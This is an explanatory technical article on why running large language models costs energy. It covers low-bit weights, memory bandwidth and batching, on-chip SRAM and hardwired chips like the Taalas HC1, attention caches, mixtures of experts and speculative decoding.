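Microsoft's BitNet models limit each weight to −1, 0 or 1, so a weight carries about 1.58 bits of information (log₂ 3). Instead of multiplying each input by a weight, the chip can add the input to the total, subtract it or skip it. Developers train the models with these three values from the start, because rounding a finished model this coarsely would badly damage it.

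How much energy ternary weights save depends on what they are compared with. In Horowitz's figures, an eight-bit multiplication plus a 32-bit addition takes 0.3 picojoules, and the addition alone takes 0.1, so removing the multiplication cuts the energy to a third. A 16-bit floating-point multiply-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so replacing it with the same addition cuts the energy to a fifteenth. Most of this larger saving comes from dropping 16-bit floating point, which ordinary eight-bit and four-bit networks have already done.

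Existing GPUs also have no ternary multipliers, so software has to unpack the weights into a format the chip can use. Abdelfattah Lab's *Quantifying GPU Performance overhead for Quantizated LLMs* points out that unpacking compressed weights may add no visible delay, because the chip is often waiting for memory anyway, but it still takes energy.

Another approach simplifies the inputs instead of the weights. In *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Jaiswal, Datta and Makin (2025) trained networks whose units output only 0 or 1, so a layer just looks up the weights of the active units and adds them. In tests on GPUs with small image-recognition tasks, these networks came close to the accuracy of ordinary ones trained with the same algorithm, although that algorithm is less effective than the standard training method. The tenfold energy saving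 they report is a projection for hardware that nobody has built.

### Logarithms and lower voltages

A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A chip can also multiply by adding if it stores each number as a power of two. To multiply 2^1.25 by 2^2.5, it adds the exponents to get 2^3.75. Dally calculates that a four-bit logarithmic format has a worst-case rounding error of 9%, compared with 13% for floating point and 33% for integers.

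Addition is difficult because the chip has to convert logarithms back into ordinary numbers before adding them. Nvidia has applied for a patent on a way to put off most of this conversion. The chip groups the products by the fractional part of their exponents (0.75 in the example), uses the whole-number part to shift each one into place, and keeps a separate total for each fraction. It then needs only one conversion per total, even after summing 100,000 products. Dally doesn't give a measured energy saving for this design, and says logarithmic numbers haven't caught on commercially because floating point is almost as good.

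*Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) estimates the energy saving from a related method, which rounds only the weights to powers of two or √2 times those powers. Based on published circuit simulations, it projects that the method would cut the energy per multiplication by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 when weights and inputs are four-bit. At eight bits, the method would use more energy than ordinary integers. The saving also shrinks when a model writes text one token at a time, because memory then uses most of the energy.

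Lowering the voltage reduces the energy of arithmetic in any digital format. Nvidia researchers built an experimental four-bit accelerator that runs at voltages from 1.05 down to 0.46. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so an operation at the lowest setting should use about a fifth of the energy it uses at the highest. But transistors also switch more slowly at low voltage, and the chip's measured clock speed falls from 1,760 MHz to 152 MHz. A company would need almost 12 chips at the lowest voltage to match the speed of one at full voltage, so the savings on electricity would have to cover the cost of the extra chips.

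At 0.46 volts, the test chip performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, or about 10 femtojoules per operation, when half of its inputs were zero. Dally lists 9 trillion for Nvidia's H100 at eight bits, but the H100 is a complete commercial GPU, while the test chip covers 0.153 square millimetres. Designers can't keep lowering the voltage indefinitely to save energy, because transistors leak current even when they aren't switching, and the slower clock needed at lower voltage gives them more time to leak during each operation.

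## The cost of moving weights, and chips that avoid it

Nvidia's figure of 10 femtojoules for a four-bit multiply-add excludes the energy needed to move the weight to the multiplier. A large model has too many weights to store next to the arithmetic units, so a GPU keeps them on separate memory chips and fetches them again for each step of output. When the GPU serves only one user, fetching the weights takes far more time and energy than the arithmetic.

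### From memory to multiplier

Data-centre GPUs and TPUs keep weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor. DRAM is the ordinary main memory of computers and stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. To read a weight, the memory senses the charge and sends the bits down through the stack and across to the processor. The weight then travels along the processor's internal wires to a small memory near the arithmetic units, and then into a multiplier.

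*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) models the energy used by these steps for a 16-bit weight on the A100, an Nvidia GPU from 2020. Reading the weight from external memory takes 320 picojoules, moving it across the chip takes 80, and the multiply-add takes 1.1, so arithmetic uses less than 0.3% of the energy.

The differences in delay are smaller. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give 10 to 100 nanoseconds for a read from DRAM. A read from on-chip memory takes from about one to a few tens of nanoseconds, depending on the memory's size and distance, and Li gives 3 to 4 nanoseconds for an eight-bit multiplier.

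A GPU can avoid most of the wait for DRAM by requesting weights before it needs them, since their order is known in advance. One stack of HBM4, the newest generation, delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second in Ma and Patterson's comparison. If each read takes 100 nanoseconds, the GPU must have about 164,000 bytes in transit at any moment to keep the stack busy, or roughly 5,000 reads of 32 bytes each. GPUs can handle that many, so their usual limit is bandwidth, the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second.

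### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it fetches from memory. In 2009, Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published a simple rule, the roofline, for working out how fast a chip can run a program of a given intensity:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, bandwidth × intensity)

On a graph, speed rises in a straight line as intensity increases until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat.

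Nvidia's B200 can perform about 1,930 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and its memory delivers about 8 trillion bytes per second. Suppose it runs a language model for one user. During decoding, when the model produces its output one token at a time, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the intensity is 1 operation per byte. At that intensity, the memory can supply weights for only 8 trillion operations per second. This is 0.4% of the GPU's peak, so its arithmetic units are idle 99.6% of the time.

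Storing weights in four bits instead of 16 lets the same memory deliver four times as many weights per second, so a single user gets up to four times as many tokens per second. But the B200 can also do about four times as much arithmetic with four-bit weights, so it still runs at 0.4% of its peak.

The GPU is much busier when processing a prompt than when decoding. All the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the GPU can fetch a weight once and apply it to every token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has an intensity of about 1,000, so arithmetic limits the speed. Decoding can't work this way because the model has to choose each token before it can compute the next one.

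The mismatch has grown. Ma and Patterson report that Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose by a factor of only 17. A program therefore needed nearly five times the intensity to keep the newer chips busy. The price of a given capacity or bandwidth of HBM also rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, whereas standard DRAM got cheaper over a similar period.

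### Sharing each read among many users

The usual remedy is to process many users' requests together as a batch. The GPU fetches each weight once and multiplies it by a different input for each user, so with 16-bit weights the intensity roughly equals the number of users. The B200 reaches about 27% of its peak with a batch of 64 and would need a batch of about 240 to reach its full peak.

A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights occupies 14 gigabytes. The B200 needs 1.75 milliseconds to read the weights, so it can produce at most about 570 tokens per second for a single user. It can maintain that speed for each of 200 users at once, because the extra arithmetic fits into time the chip would otherwise spend idle. Beyond about 240 users, each user's output slows.

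Batching divides the energy of the read in the same way. Li assumes that memory uses 20 picojoules per bit, so one token takes

14 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits × 20 picojoules = 2.24 joules

If 64 users share the read, it takes 0.035 joules for each of them.

Li gives 20 picojoules as the figure for LPDDR5, the low-power memory in phones and laptops, and uses it for the A100's HBM as well. That now looks too high for either. Dividing the power by the bandwidth in Ma and Patterson's approximate comparison of memory types gives these figures:

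| Memory | Picojoules per bit | One read of 14 GB (joules) | Per token in a batch of 64 (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5, used in servers and desktop computers | 29 | 3.3 | 0.051 |
| Li's assumption | 20 | 2.24 | 0.035 |
| LPDDR5 | 7.4 | 0.82 | 0.013 |
| HBM4 | 3.1 | 0.34 | 0.005 |

At Li's figure of 1.1 picojoules per multiply-add, the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.008 joules. So with HBM4 and a batch of 64, fetching the weights takes less energy than multiplying by them.

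Fetching a four-bit weight from HBM4 takes about 12 picojoules, or 1,200 times Nvidia's figure of 10 femtojoules for a four-bit multiply-add. Even when a batch of 64 shares each fetch, the fetch uses 19 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Chip designers have cut the energy of arithmetic so much that batches now have to be far larger before the arithmetic uses more energy than the fetch.

Batches can't grow indefinitely, partly because users share the weights but each conversation has its own attention cache, a store of intermediate results that the GPU has to read separately. Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, which divide a layer into blocks of weights and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts per layer and sends each token to eight, so in a batch of 64 each expert handles two tokens on average. Each expert's intensity is therefore close to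 that of decoding for two users.

Large batches also slow down each user's output, so a GPU operator who wants low latency can't serve many users at once, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). Benchmarks by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, suggest that this trade-off depends heavily on the hardware. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, has 20 times the throughput of the older H100s when each user receives 40 tokens per second, and 100 times when each receives 120. A phone that runs a model for its owner has only one user, so it can't spread the work of moving the weights across several.

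### Lee and Bruck's disjunction constant

Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, express the imbalance between memory and arithmetic as one number, the operation-operand disjunction constant:

G = energy to move one bit one metre ÷ energy of one operation

The values Lee and Bruck report don't quite follow this definition. The two researchers divide the energy of one 64-bit memory access, whatever the distance, by the energy of one operation. On a 7-nanometre chip, a 32-bit floating-point operation takes 1.31 picojoules and an access to standard DRAM takes about 1,300 picojoules, so G is 992. For HBM and the fast memory on graphics cards, G is between 190 and 366. Lee and Bruck conclude that G is between 200 and 1,000 in modern systems. For a cache, the small memory on the processor itself, older measurements put G at only 2.5 to 25.

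Despite these ratios, a neural network can spend far less than 1,000 times as much energy on memory as on arithmetic, because each memory access supports many multiply-adds. A 64-bit access fetches four 16-bit weights, and a batch of 64 uses each weight 64 times, so one access supports 256 multiply-adds. At the 250 to 450 picojoules that Lee and Bruck list for HBM, the access adds 1 to 1.8 picojoules to each multiply-add, about as much as the arithmetic itself.

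Lee and Bruck also work out how much energy a designer could save by moving the arithmetic closer to the data. If the distance falls from d to d′, and the energy of moving a bit grows as distance to the power β, total energy falls by a factor of

(1 + G) ÷ (1 + G × (d′/d)^β)

They take β to be between 1 and 3. With G = 1,000 and β = 2, reducing the distance from a centimetre to a micrometre would save a factor of about 1,000. The saving cannot exceed a factor of 1 + G, because the arithmetic still takes energy. Lee and Bruck's theorem guarantees only a factor of the square root of G, or about 32 here. Real hardware may save even less, because in the formula memory energy depends only on distance, whereas reading a DRAM cell takes energy even if the multiplier is next to it.

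They expect G to reach 3,000 by 2030 if present trends in wiring continue. In absolute terms, though, HBM's energy per bit is falling. Ma and Patterson's figures for HBM4 imply about 195 picojoules per 64 bits, below the range Lee and Bruck give for earlier HBM.

### Chips that keep the weights on board

A processor can avoid external memory if it is filled with SRAM, memory built from the same transistors as the arithmetic circuits. The weights still have to move, but over a much shorter distance. In the older measurements that Lee and Bruck cite, an access to on-chip cache takes 10 to 100 picojoules, compared with 1,300 to 2,600 for external DRAM. SRAM also has far more bandwidth, because the data doesn't have to pass through the limited connections at the edge of the chip.

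The companies Groq and Cerebras built their first chips on this principle. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, and in March 2026 it announced the Groq 3 language processing unit, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Each Cerebras processor takes up a whole silicon wafer, a disc that manufacturers would normally cut into many separate chips.

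These machines can be several times faster than a GPU for a single user. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* lists about 2,000 tokens per second for Cerebras and 600 for Groq on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights. The Groq figure predates Nvidia's version of the chip. Notebookcheck reports 353 tokens per second for Nvidia's B200 GPU on the same model, but that figure comes from Taalas, a startup that competes with Nvidia, Cerebras and Groq.

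The drawback of SRAM is its low capacity, because each bit takes about six transistors. Each tray of NVIDIA's LPX rack has eight Groq chips with 4 gigabytes of SRAM in total, or half a gigabyte per chip, so the 14-gigabyte model in the example above would need 28 chips. A full rack has 32 trays and holds 128 gigabytes. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, so at eight bits per weight it would fill more than five racks. Four B200 GPUs would have just enough external memory to hold it.

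A Cerebras wafer has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, so DeepSeek R1 would need 16 wafers. SemiAnalysis points out that the company's new CS-4 system reuses the previous wafer, so its capacity hasn't grown. Ma and Patterson think SRAM alone is not enough for language models. They note that Groq and Cerebras both planned their chips about a decade ago, when models were far smaller, and later had to add external DRAM.

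SRAM suits work with low arithmetic intensity, such as decoding for a few users who will pay for speed. With large batches, a GPU's slower memory matters much less, and the chip area that SRAM takes up might be better used for multipliers.

### Processors inside or beside the memory

Designers can also leave the weights in DRAM and move the arithmetic to them. Ma and Patterson distinguish two versions. In processing-in-memory, small processors share a chip with the DRAM. In processing-near-memory, the processor is on a separate chip close by, for instance directly under the memory.

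Ma and Patterson estimate that putting memory and processor on one chip provides 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, compared with 2 to 5 times for separate chips. But they prefer separate chips for data centres. Logic circuits made with the DRAM manufacturing process are slower and use more power than those made with the process used for processors. They also take up room that could hold data, and heat limits how much arithmetic a memory chip can do.

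Writing software for these chips is also difficult, because each small processor works on its own bank of 32 to 64 megabytes. A programmer must divide the 14-gigabyte model into at least 219 pieces that rarely need to exchange data. A processor beside the memory can work with 16 to 32 gigabytes, enough for the whole model.

The French company UPMEM sells DRAM with built-in processors. According to the company, an operation on a 64-bit number takes 3,010 picojoules on a conventional server and 170 on its hardware, about 18 times less. Lee and Bruck also cite an independent evaluation of several database operations, in which some used 11% to 20% less energy on UPMEM's chips and others used 58% more. The evaluation didn't test neural networks, so the results are weak evidence of how a language model would perform, but they do show that putting processors close to memory doesn't always save energy.

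Ma and Patterson consider stacking more promising. An HBM stack already has a logic chip at the bottom that handles communication with the processor. If that chip also did the multiplication, the bandwidth would stay the same, but moving the data would take a third to a half of the power because the path would be shorter. A custom stack with more vertical connections could also raise the bandwidth. Stacked chips are hard to cool because they have less surface for their volume, but decoding needs so little arithmetic per byte that the processor can run at a low voltage and clock speed, which produces less heat.

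Ma and Patterson also recommend stacks of flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes, over ten times as much as the HBM4 stack they compare it with, at the same reading speed. A large model would therefore fit on fewer chips, which would spend less time exchanging data. Frequent writing wears flash out, but the weights of a finished model don't change. The flash itself wouldn't save energy, since it may use up to twice as much as HBM4 per bit read.

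All these proposals are meant to improve memory or communication, and none adds arithmetic capacity. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, argue that a giant chip's high peak speed does little for decoding. They are more open to processing-in-memory for phones, because phones run smaller models and serve only one user.

### Weights built into the circuit

A finished model's weights are constants, so a manufacturer can build them into the chip. Li's design replaces general multipliers with circuits that each multiply by one fixed number. Suppose a weight is 0.375, which is 1/4 + 1/8. Dividing a binary number by 4 or 8 shifts its digits, which fixed wires can do without gates. The circuit shifts the input by two places and by three places, then adds the results. By Li's count, this takes 16 gates, compared with about 250 for a general eight-bit multiplier. A weight of 7 needs one subtraction, because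 7 is 8 − 1, and a weight of zero needs no circuit.

The average saving is smaller. In Li's simulation, a complete multiply-add with a fixed weight takes 243 gates and a general one takes 1,180, a factor of 4.85. A prototype on a reprogrammable chip achieved a factor of 1.81, and Li's estimate falls to 1.62 after allowing for the extra wiring.

Most of the energy saving comes from not fetching weights from memory. In Li's model, one multiply-add takes 4.05 picojoules on the hardwired chip and 201 on a GPU with eight-bit weights, a factor of 50. The GPU figure includes 160 picojoules for reading the weight from DRAM and 40 for on-chip wires, and it assumes the GPU uses each weight only once. If the GPU spread both amounts over a batch of 64, it would need about 4.1 picojoules per multiply-add, about the same as the hardwired chip. If it spread only the DRAM read, it would still use about 11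 times as much energy as the hardwired chip.

Li's chip also leaves attention to an ordinary processor, because the attention cache is different for every conversation and can't be part of a fixed circuit. With a laptop CPU handling attention, Li expects 10 to 20 tokens per second and a total power of 7 to 12 watts. At 20 tokens per second, that is 0.35 to 0.6 joules per token, several times the energy per token of the hardwired chip alone.

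### Taalas and its hardwired Llama

Nobody has manufactured Li's design, but Taalas, a startup in Toronto, has built a chip on the same principle. Its HC1, unveiled in February 2026, runs only Llama 3.1 8B. The weights are in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory fixes in the chip's metal layers. The chip also has some SRAM for the attention cache and for small adjustments to the model. Ljubisa Bajic, the company's co-founder and chief executive, told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores a four-bit weight and multiplies by it. He said the method is fully digital but wouldn't explain how it works.

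The chip covers 815 square millimetres, close to the largest size that a factory can make in one piece. Taalas measured the chip's speed at 16,960 tokens per second for one user, 48 times the speed it gives for the B200. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) describes a trial of the public demo, which displayed speeds of 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second on typical questions. Even with only three bits per weight, a conventional chip would have to read about 51 trillion bytes per second to match the HC1, more than six times what the B200's memory can deliver.

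This speed comes with some loss of accuracy. Bajic explains in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 uses a mixture of three-bit and six-bit weights, which makes the model's answers somewhat worse than on a GPU. The next generation, HC2, will use a standard four-bit floating-point format.

An HC1 card draws about 200 watts, so each token takes 200 ÷ 16,960 = 0.012 joules. For a comparison with the B200, suppose the GPU draws its full rated power of about 1,000 watts and the 353 tokens per second went to a single user. The speed fits that assumption, since with 16-bit weights the memory would limit one user to about 500 tokens per second. Suppose also that adding users doesn't slow the GPU down until its arithmetic units are full:

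| Users sharing one B200 | Total tokens per second | Joules per token | Compared with HC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 2.8 | 240 times as much |
| 64 | 22,600 | 0.044 | 3.8 times as much |
| 240 | 84,700 | 0.012 | the same |

These are estimates based on the GPU's rated power, not measurements. They favor the GPU in one respect, because they leave out the attention cache it has to read for each extra user. However, the B200 could also use four-bit weights, which would make it faster and more efficient. The HC1 might be able to serve several users in turn and produce more tokens for the same power. The rest of the server also uses power. A machine with ten HC1 cards draws 2,500 watts, which raises the HC1's figure to 0.015 joules per token if all ten run at full speed.

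In the terms used for the edge detector, the B200's hardware overhead in energy is about 240 when it serves one user and roughly one to four when it serves many. Some of that overhead comes from the HC1's shorter weights, so it would be lower for an identical network. The speed per user that Taalas advertises is a real advantage, because batching doesn't speed up an individual answer. Its larger claims about power don't apply to a busy data centre, where operators already share each read of the weights among many users.

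### What fixed weights give up

The owner of an HC1 can adjust how much text the model considers at once and fine-tune it with low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that the chip keeps in SRAM. But replacing Llama with a different model requires a new chip. To make one, Taalas changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers, and it says it can go from a new set of weights to working cards in two months. A company executive told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as making a reasonable number of chips for it.

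But a chip that takes two months to make has to stay useful long enough to pay for itself. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the model was 19 months old when Taalas unveiled the HC1. Bajic concedes that the model is "clearly not on the leading edge". The owner of a hardwired chip has to buy another one to run a better model, which a GPU owner can install the day it comes out. A chip with fixed weights also can't run any future system that learns by changing all its weights as it works.

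The other limitation is how many weights a chip can hold. The HC1 holds 8 billion, and Taalas expects the HC2 to hold 20 billion. DeepSeek R1 would take 34 HC2 chips, which would be useless for anything else, so an operator would need enough demand for that one model to keep them in use. A mixture of experts makes this harder, because most of the chip area holds experts that a given token doesn't use.

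On August 6, 2026, AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, agreed to buy Taalas. It completed the purchase on November 17, as 박 (2026) reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. AMD is paying about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions not specified in the report. AMD (2026) plans to add Taalas's technology to its range of AI accelerators and to build systems that combine it with its Instinct GPUs.

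## Costs built into the transformer

Even a chip with every weight wired into it has to do all the arithmetic that the model's design requires. Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Ideal hardware would make each operation efficient, but developers would still have to change the network to reduce the number of operations or the amount of training data it needs.

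### What one token costs

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works like the edge detector but with far more neurons, and it handles every token separately. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens.

Attention computes three shorter vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, it multiplies the token's query by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It then averages the values of the earlier tokens, giving more weight to those with higher scores. In "Anna went home because she felt ill", the query for "she" should match the key for "Anna", so the layer adds information about Anna to the vector for "she".

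Processing a token takes about 2 FLOPs per weight, one for multiplication and one for addition. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes a block with three matrices of h × d weights each, which needs 6hd FLOPs per token.

Training costs about three times as much per token. After running the network forward, the training program works backwards through the layers. For each weight, it does one multiply-add to find out how the weight should change and another to pass the error on to the layer below. That makes 6 FLOPs per weight in total:

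training FLOPs ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

*Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) applies this rule to BERT Large, a Google language model from 2018, and gets 6 × 303.4 million × 3.3 billion = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so it needed about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 1.6 million times as many.

### The cost of a long context

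The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens. In a prompt of L tokens, each layer compares about L²/2 pairs. That is about 500,000 pairs for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a prompt of a million, so a prompt 1,000 times as long takes a million times as many comparisons.

When the model writes its answer, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the attention cache to avoid computing them again. The cache grows with every token, and with ordinary attention the chip has to read all of it to produce the next one. Its size per token is

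2 × attention layers × key-value heads × numbers per head

where the 2 stands for keys and values, and a head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side.

*Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) gives the dimensions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. It has 32 layers, and its attention layers have four key-value heads of 256 numbers each. If every layer used ordinary attention, each token would add 2 × 32 × 4 × 256 = 65,536 numbers to the cache, or 131 kilobytes at 16 bits. After 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the cache would take up 13.1 gigabytes. The model's 4 billion weights take up only 8 gigabytes, so the chip would spend more time reading the cache than the weights. Batching wouldn't reduce the time per user spent reading the cache, because each user has a separate one.

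### Linear attention and hybrids

Qwen3.5-4B actually uses ordinary attention in only eight of its layers, which cuts the cache to 3.3 gigabytes. The other 24 layers use linear attention. Such a layer doesn't store each key and value separately. It multiplies every number in the key by every number in the value and adds the resulting table to a running total:

S_new = S_old + key × value

The layer retrieves information by multiplying the query by S, a table that stays the same size however long the text gets. *HYPIC* (2026) gives the computation as proportional to L × d², where L is the length of the text and d is the length of a key, compared with L² × d for ordinary attention. Doubling the length of the text therefore doubles the computation, whereas with ordinary attention it quadruples it.

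The tables of all 24 linear layers in Qwen3.5-4B together hold about 12.6 million numbers, as many as the remaining cache holds after 768 tokens. *HYPIC* describes a larger Qwen3.5 model in which a linear layer keeps 1 mebibyte of data per user, while an ordinary attention layer keeps 256 mebibytes after 128,000 tokens.

Linear attention's fixed-size table can't keep an unlimited number of facts apart. According to *KVBuffer* (2026), simple linear attention is worse than ordinary attention at retrieving details from long texts, and recent models mix the two to keep that ability. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) lists three linear layers for each ordinary one in the largest Qwen3.5, and seven in Ring-2.5-1T. Ring's ratio shrinks its cache about eightfold, and more compact keys and values bring the total reduction to about 36-fold.

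In long contexts, the few remaining ordinary layers then take the most time, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). But on shorter inputs of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, *SketchSSM* (2026) found that linear attention took 42% to 75% of the decoding time in three recent hybrids run with the largest possible batches. With linear attention, the GPU has to read and update a separate table for every user, even if the conversation is short.

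### Reading only part of the cache

DeepSeek instead keeps a cache for the whole text, but compresses it and has most layers read only a small part. Its DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model accepts up to a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that a small component called an indexer scores the cache entries, and the layer then attends to the 512 highest-scoring entries and the most recent tokens. The indexer still has to scan the full context at least once, but many layers reuse its choices or search only a shortlist.

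The model also merges neighbouring tokens into single entries, shares entries between layers and stores them in four bits. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than that of DeepSeek's first model. With a million tokens of context, the difference looks like this:

| | Cache for one user | Time for a B200 to read it once |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's first design | 389 GB | 49 milliseconds |
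| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 GB | 0.11 milliseconds |

The first design is hypothetical at this context length, and its cache wouldn't fit on two B200s. The newer model is even faster than the table suggests, because it doesn't read the whole cache at every layer. Lengthening its context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises computation per output token by only a quarter.

DeepSeek reports that this model, before its final training stages, is about as good at knowledge, reasoning and coding as the earlier V4-Pro, which has three times as many weights. This shows that a strong model can work with a very small cache. Better training data accounts for some of the result, though, and could hide any harm from compressing the cache.

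### Using only some of the weights

In a dense transformer, every token uses every weight, so a question about cooking also passes through whatever weights the model uses for tax law. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward part with a set of experts, and a small learned layer called the router scores them and picks a few for each token.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The model card from Kimi lists 896 experts per layer, of which each token uses 16, plus two that every token shares. These are its proportions next to those of the DeepSeek models and its predecessor, which Moonshot describes in *Kimi K2* (2025):

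| Model | Total weights | Active weights per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

Kimi K3 therefore needs about 0.2 trillion FLOPs per token, while a dense model of the same size would need 5.6 trillion. This 27-fold difference overstates the saving, because a much smaller dense model might be just as capable. *K2-Horizon* (2026) allows a fairer comparison. Its mixture of experts has 36 billion weights and uses 4 billion per token, and it scored within a few points of a dense model with 32 billion weights on every benchmark. In that comparison, the mixture of experts cut the arithmetic to about a seventh.

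The operator still has to keep all the weights in memory. At four bits each, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 linked accelerators.

### Why scattered zeros save so little

Developers can also set the least useful individual weights to zero, which is called pruning. If half the weights are zero, half the multiplications are unnecessary. But a GPU's matrix units multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so a block takes just as long when half its weights are zeros in random places.

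To skip the zeros, the GPU needs a record of where they are, and one bit per weight is enough. With half of the weights removed, a 16-bit model needs an average of 8 + 1 = 9 bits per original weight, a saving of 44%. A 4-bit model needs 2 + 1 = 3 bits, a saving of only 25%. The GPU would also have to collect the inputs that match the remaining weights, and its matrix units aren't built for that.

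*Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a common compromise in which the GPU loads compressed weights, restores the zeros and multiplies the full block. This reduces memory traffic but saves no arithmetic. A mixture of experts saves arithmetic by skipping entire blocks, so the matrix units can process the rest at full speed.

### One token at a time

Kimi K3 has 93 layers and generates one token at a time, so a 1,000-token answer takes 93,000 layer computations in sequence. Even a chip with unlimited parallel arithmetic would have to do them one after another.

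Speculative decoding avoids part of this by having a small, fast draft model guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt. The program always keeps a token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. Otherwise, it keeps the token only some of the time. For example, if the draft model gave "course" a probability of 60% and the large model gives it 30%, the program keeps the word half the time. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and takes a token from the large model. In theory, the finished text follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had worked alone.

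Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, give the average time per token as

(drafting time + checking time) ÷ tokens gained per round

If a pass of the large model takes 10 milliseconds, drafting takes 2, and each round yields three tokens on average, the time per token falls from 10 milliseconds to 4.

The method increases the arithmetic, because the large model also processes the tokens that the program rejects. A chip serving a single user has arithmetic to spare, but on a busy server the extra work takes capacity away from other users. In *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the speedup for Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems dropped from 1.73 times with one request to 1.21 times with 128. In *AgentSpec* (2026), a similar method was more than 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding for one request, but slower for batches above 32. The best results, such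 as the nearly fivefold speedup on a 70-billion-weight Llama model in *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026), also come from small batches.

Cheng and colleagues tried to fix this by estimating how likely each drafted token is to be accepted and checking fewer of them when the server is busy. DeepSeek used the system to serve real users. At the same total output, each V4-Flash user received text 60% to 85% faster than before, and each V4-Pro user 57% to 78% faster. The previous system already drafted one token ahead, so the gain over plain decoding should be larger. These figures come from DeepSeek's own service, but they are good evidence that speculative decoding still helps in a model with 1.6 trillion weights.

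### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, fills in several at once, not necessarily from left to right, and repeats until none are left. If it writes 32 tokens in eight rounds, it needs eight passes instead of the 32 a left-to-right model needs. But if each pass processes all 32 positions, it does eight times as much arithmetic.

Tokens that the model predicts at the same time may not fit together. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a sentence could continue with "of course" or "no problem", but a system that picks each word separately may produce "of problem". Diffusion models can reduce such clashes by filling in fewer blanks per round, which makes them slower. They also tend to let each token attend to later ones, so the keys and values keep changing and the model can't simply cache them. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) describes newer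 models that generate text block by block and can cache each finished block.

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, scaled a diffusion language model to 100 billion weights, starting from a model that wrote from left to right. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) trained a 30-billion-weight diffusion model from scratch on 23.5 trillion tokens. This model came within 2.5 points of a conventional Qwen3 model on one test of olympiad problems and one of short programs, but was further behind on tests of Chinese knowledge. Qwen3 had trained on about 1.5 times as much text.

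Inception Labs sells a diffusion model that produces 1,107 tokens per second on Nvidia GPUs. The company's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* compares the model's quality with that of cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The speed is useful, but nobody has yet shown that a diffusion model can match the best conventional models.

### The same depth for every token

A transformer normally sends every token through all its layers, so the "of" in "in front of" gets as much computation as the last digit of a difficult sum.

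DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a simple exception to this rule. Most prompt tokens pass through only the first 20 of its 40 layers and use 8 billion weights each, while generated tokens pass through all 40 layers and use 16 billion. This nearly halves the computation needed to process a prompt, but the number of layers used doesn't depend on how hard a token is.

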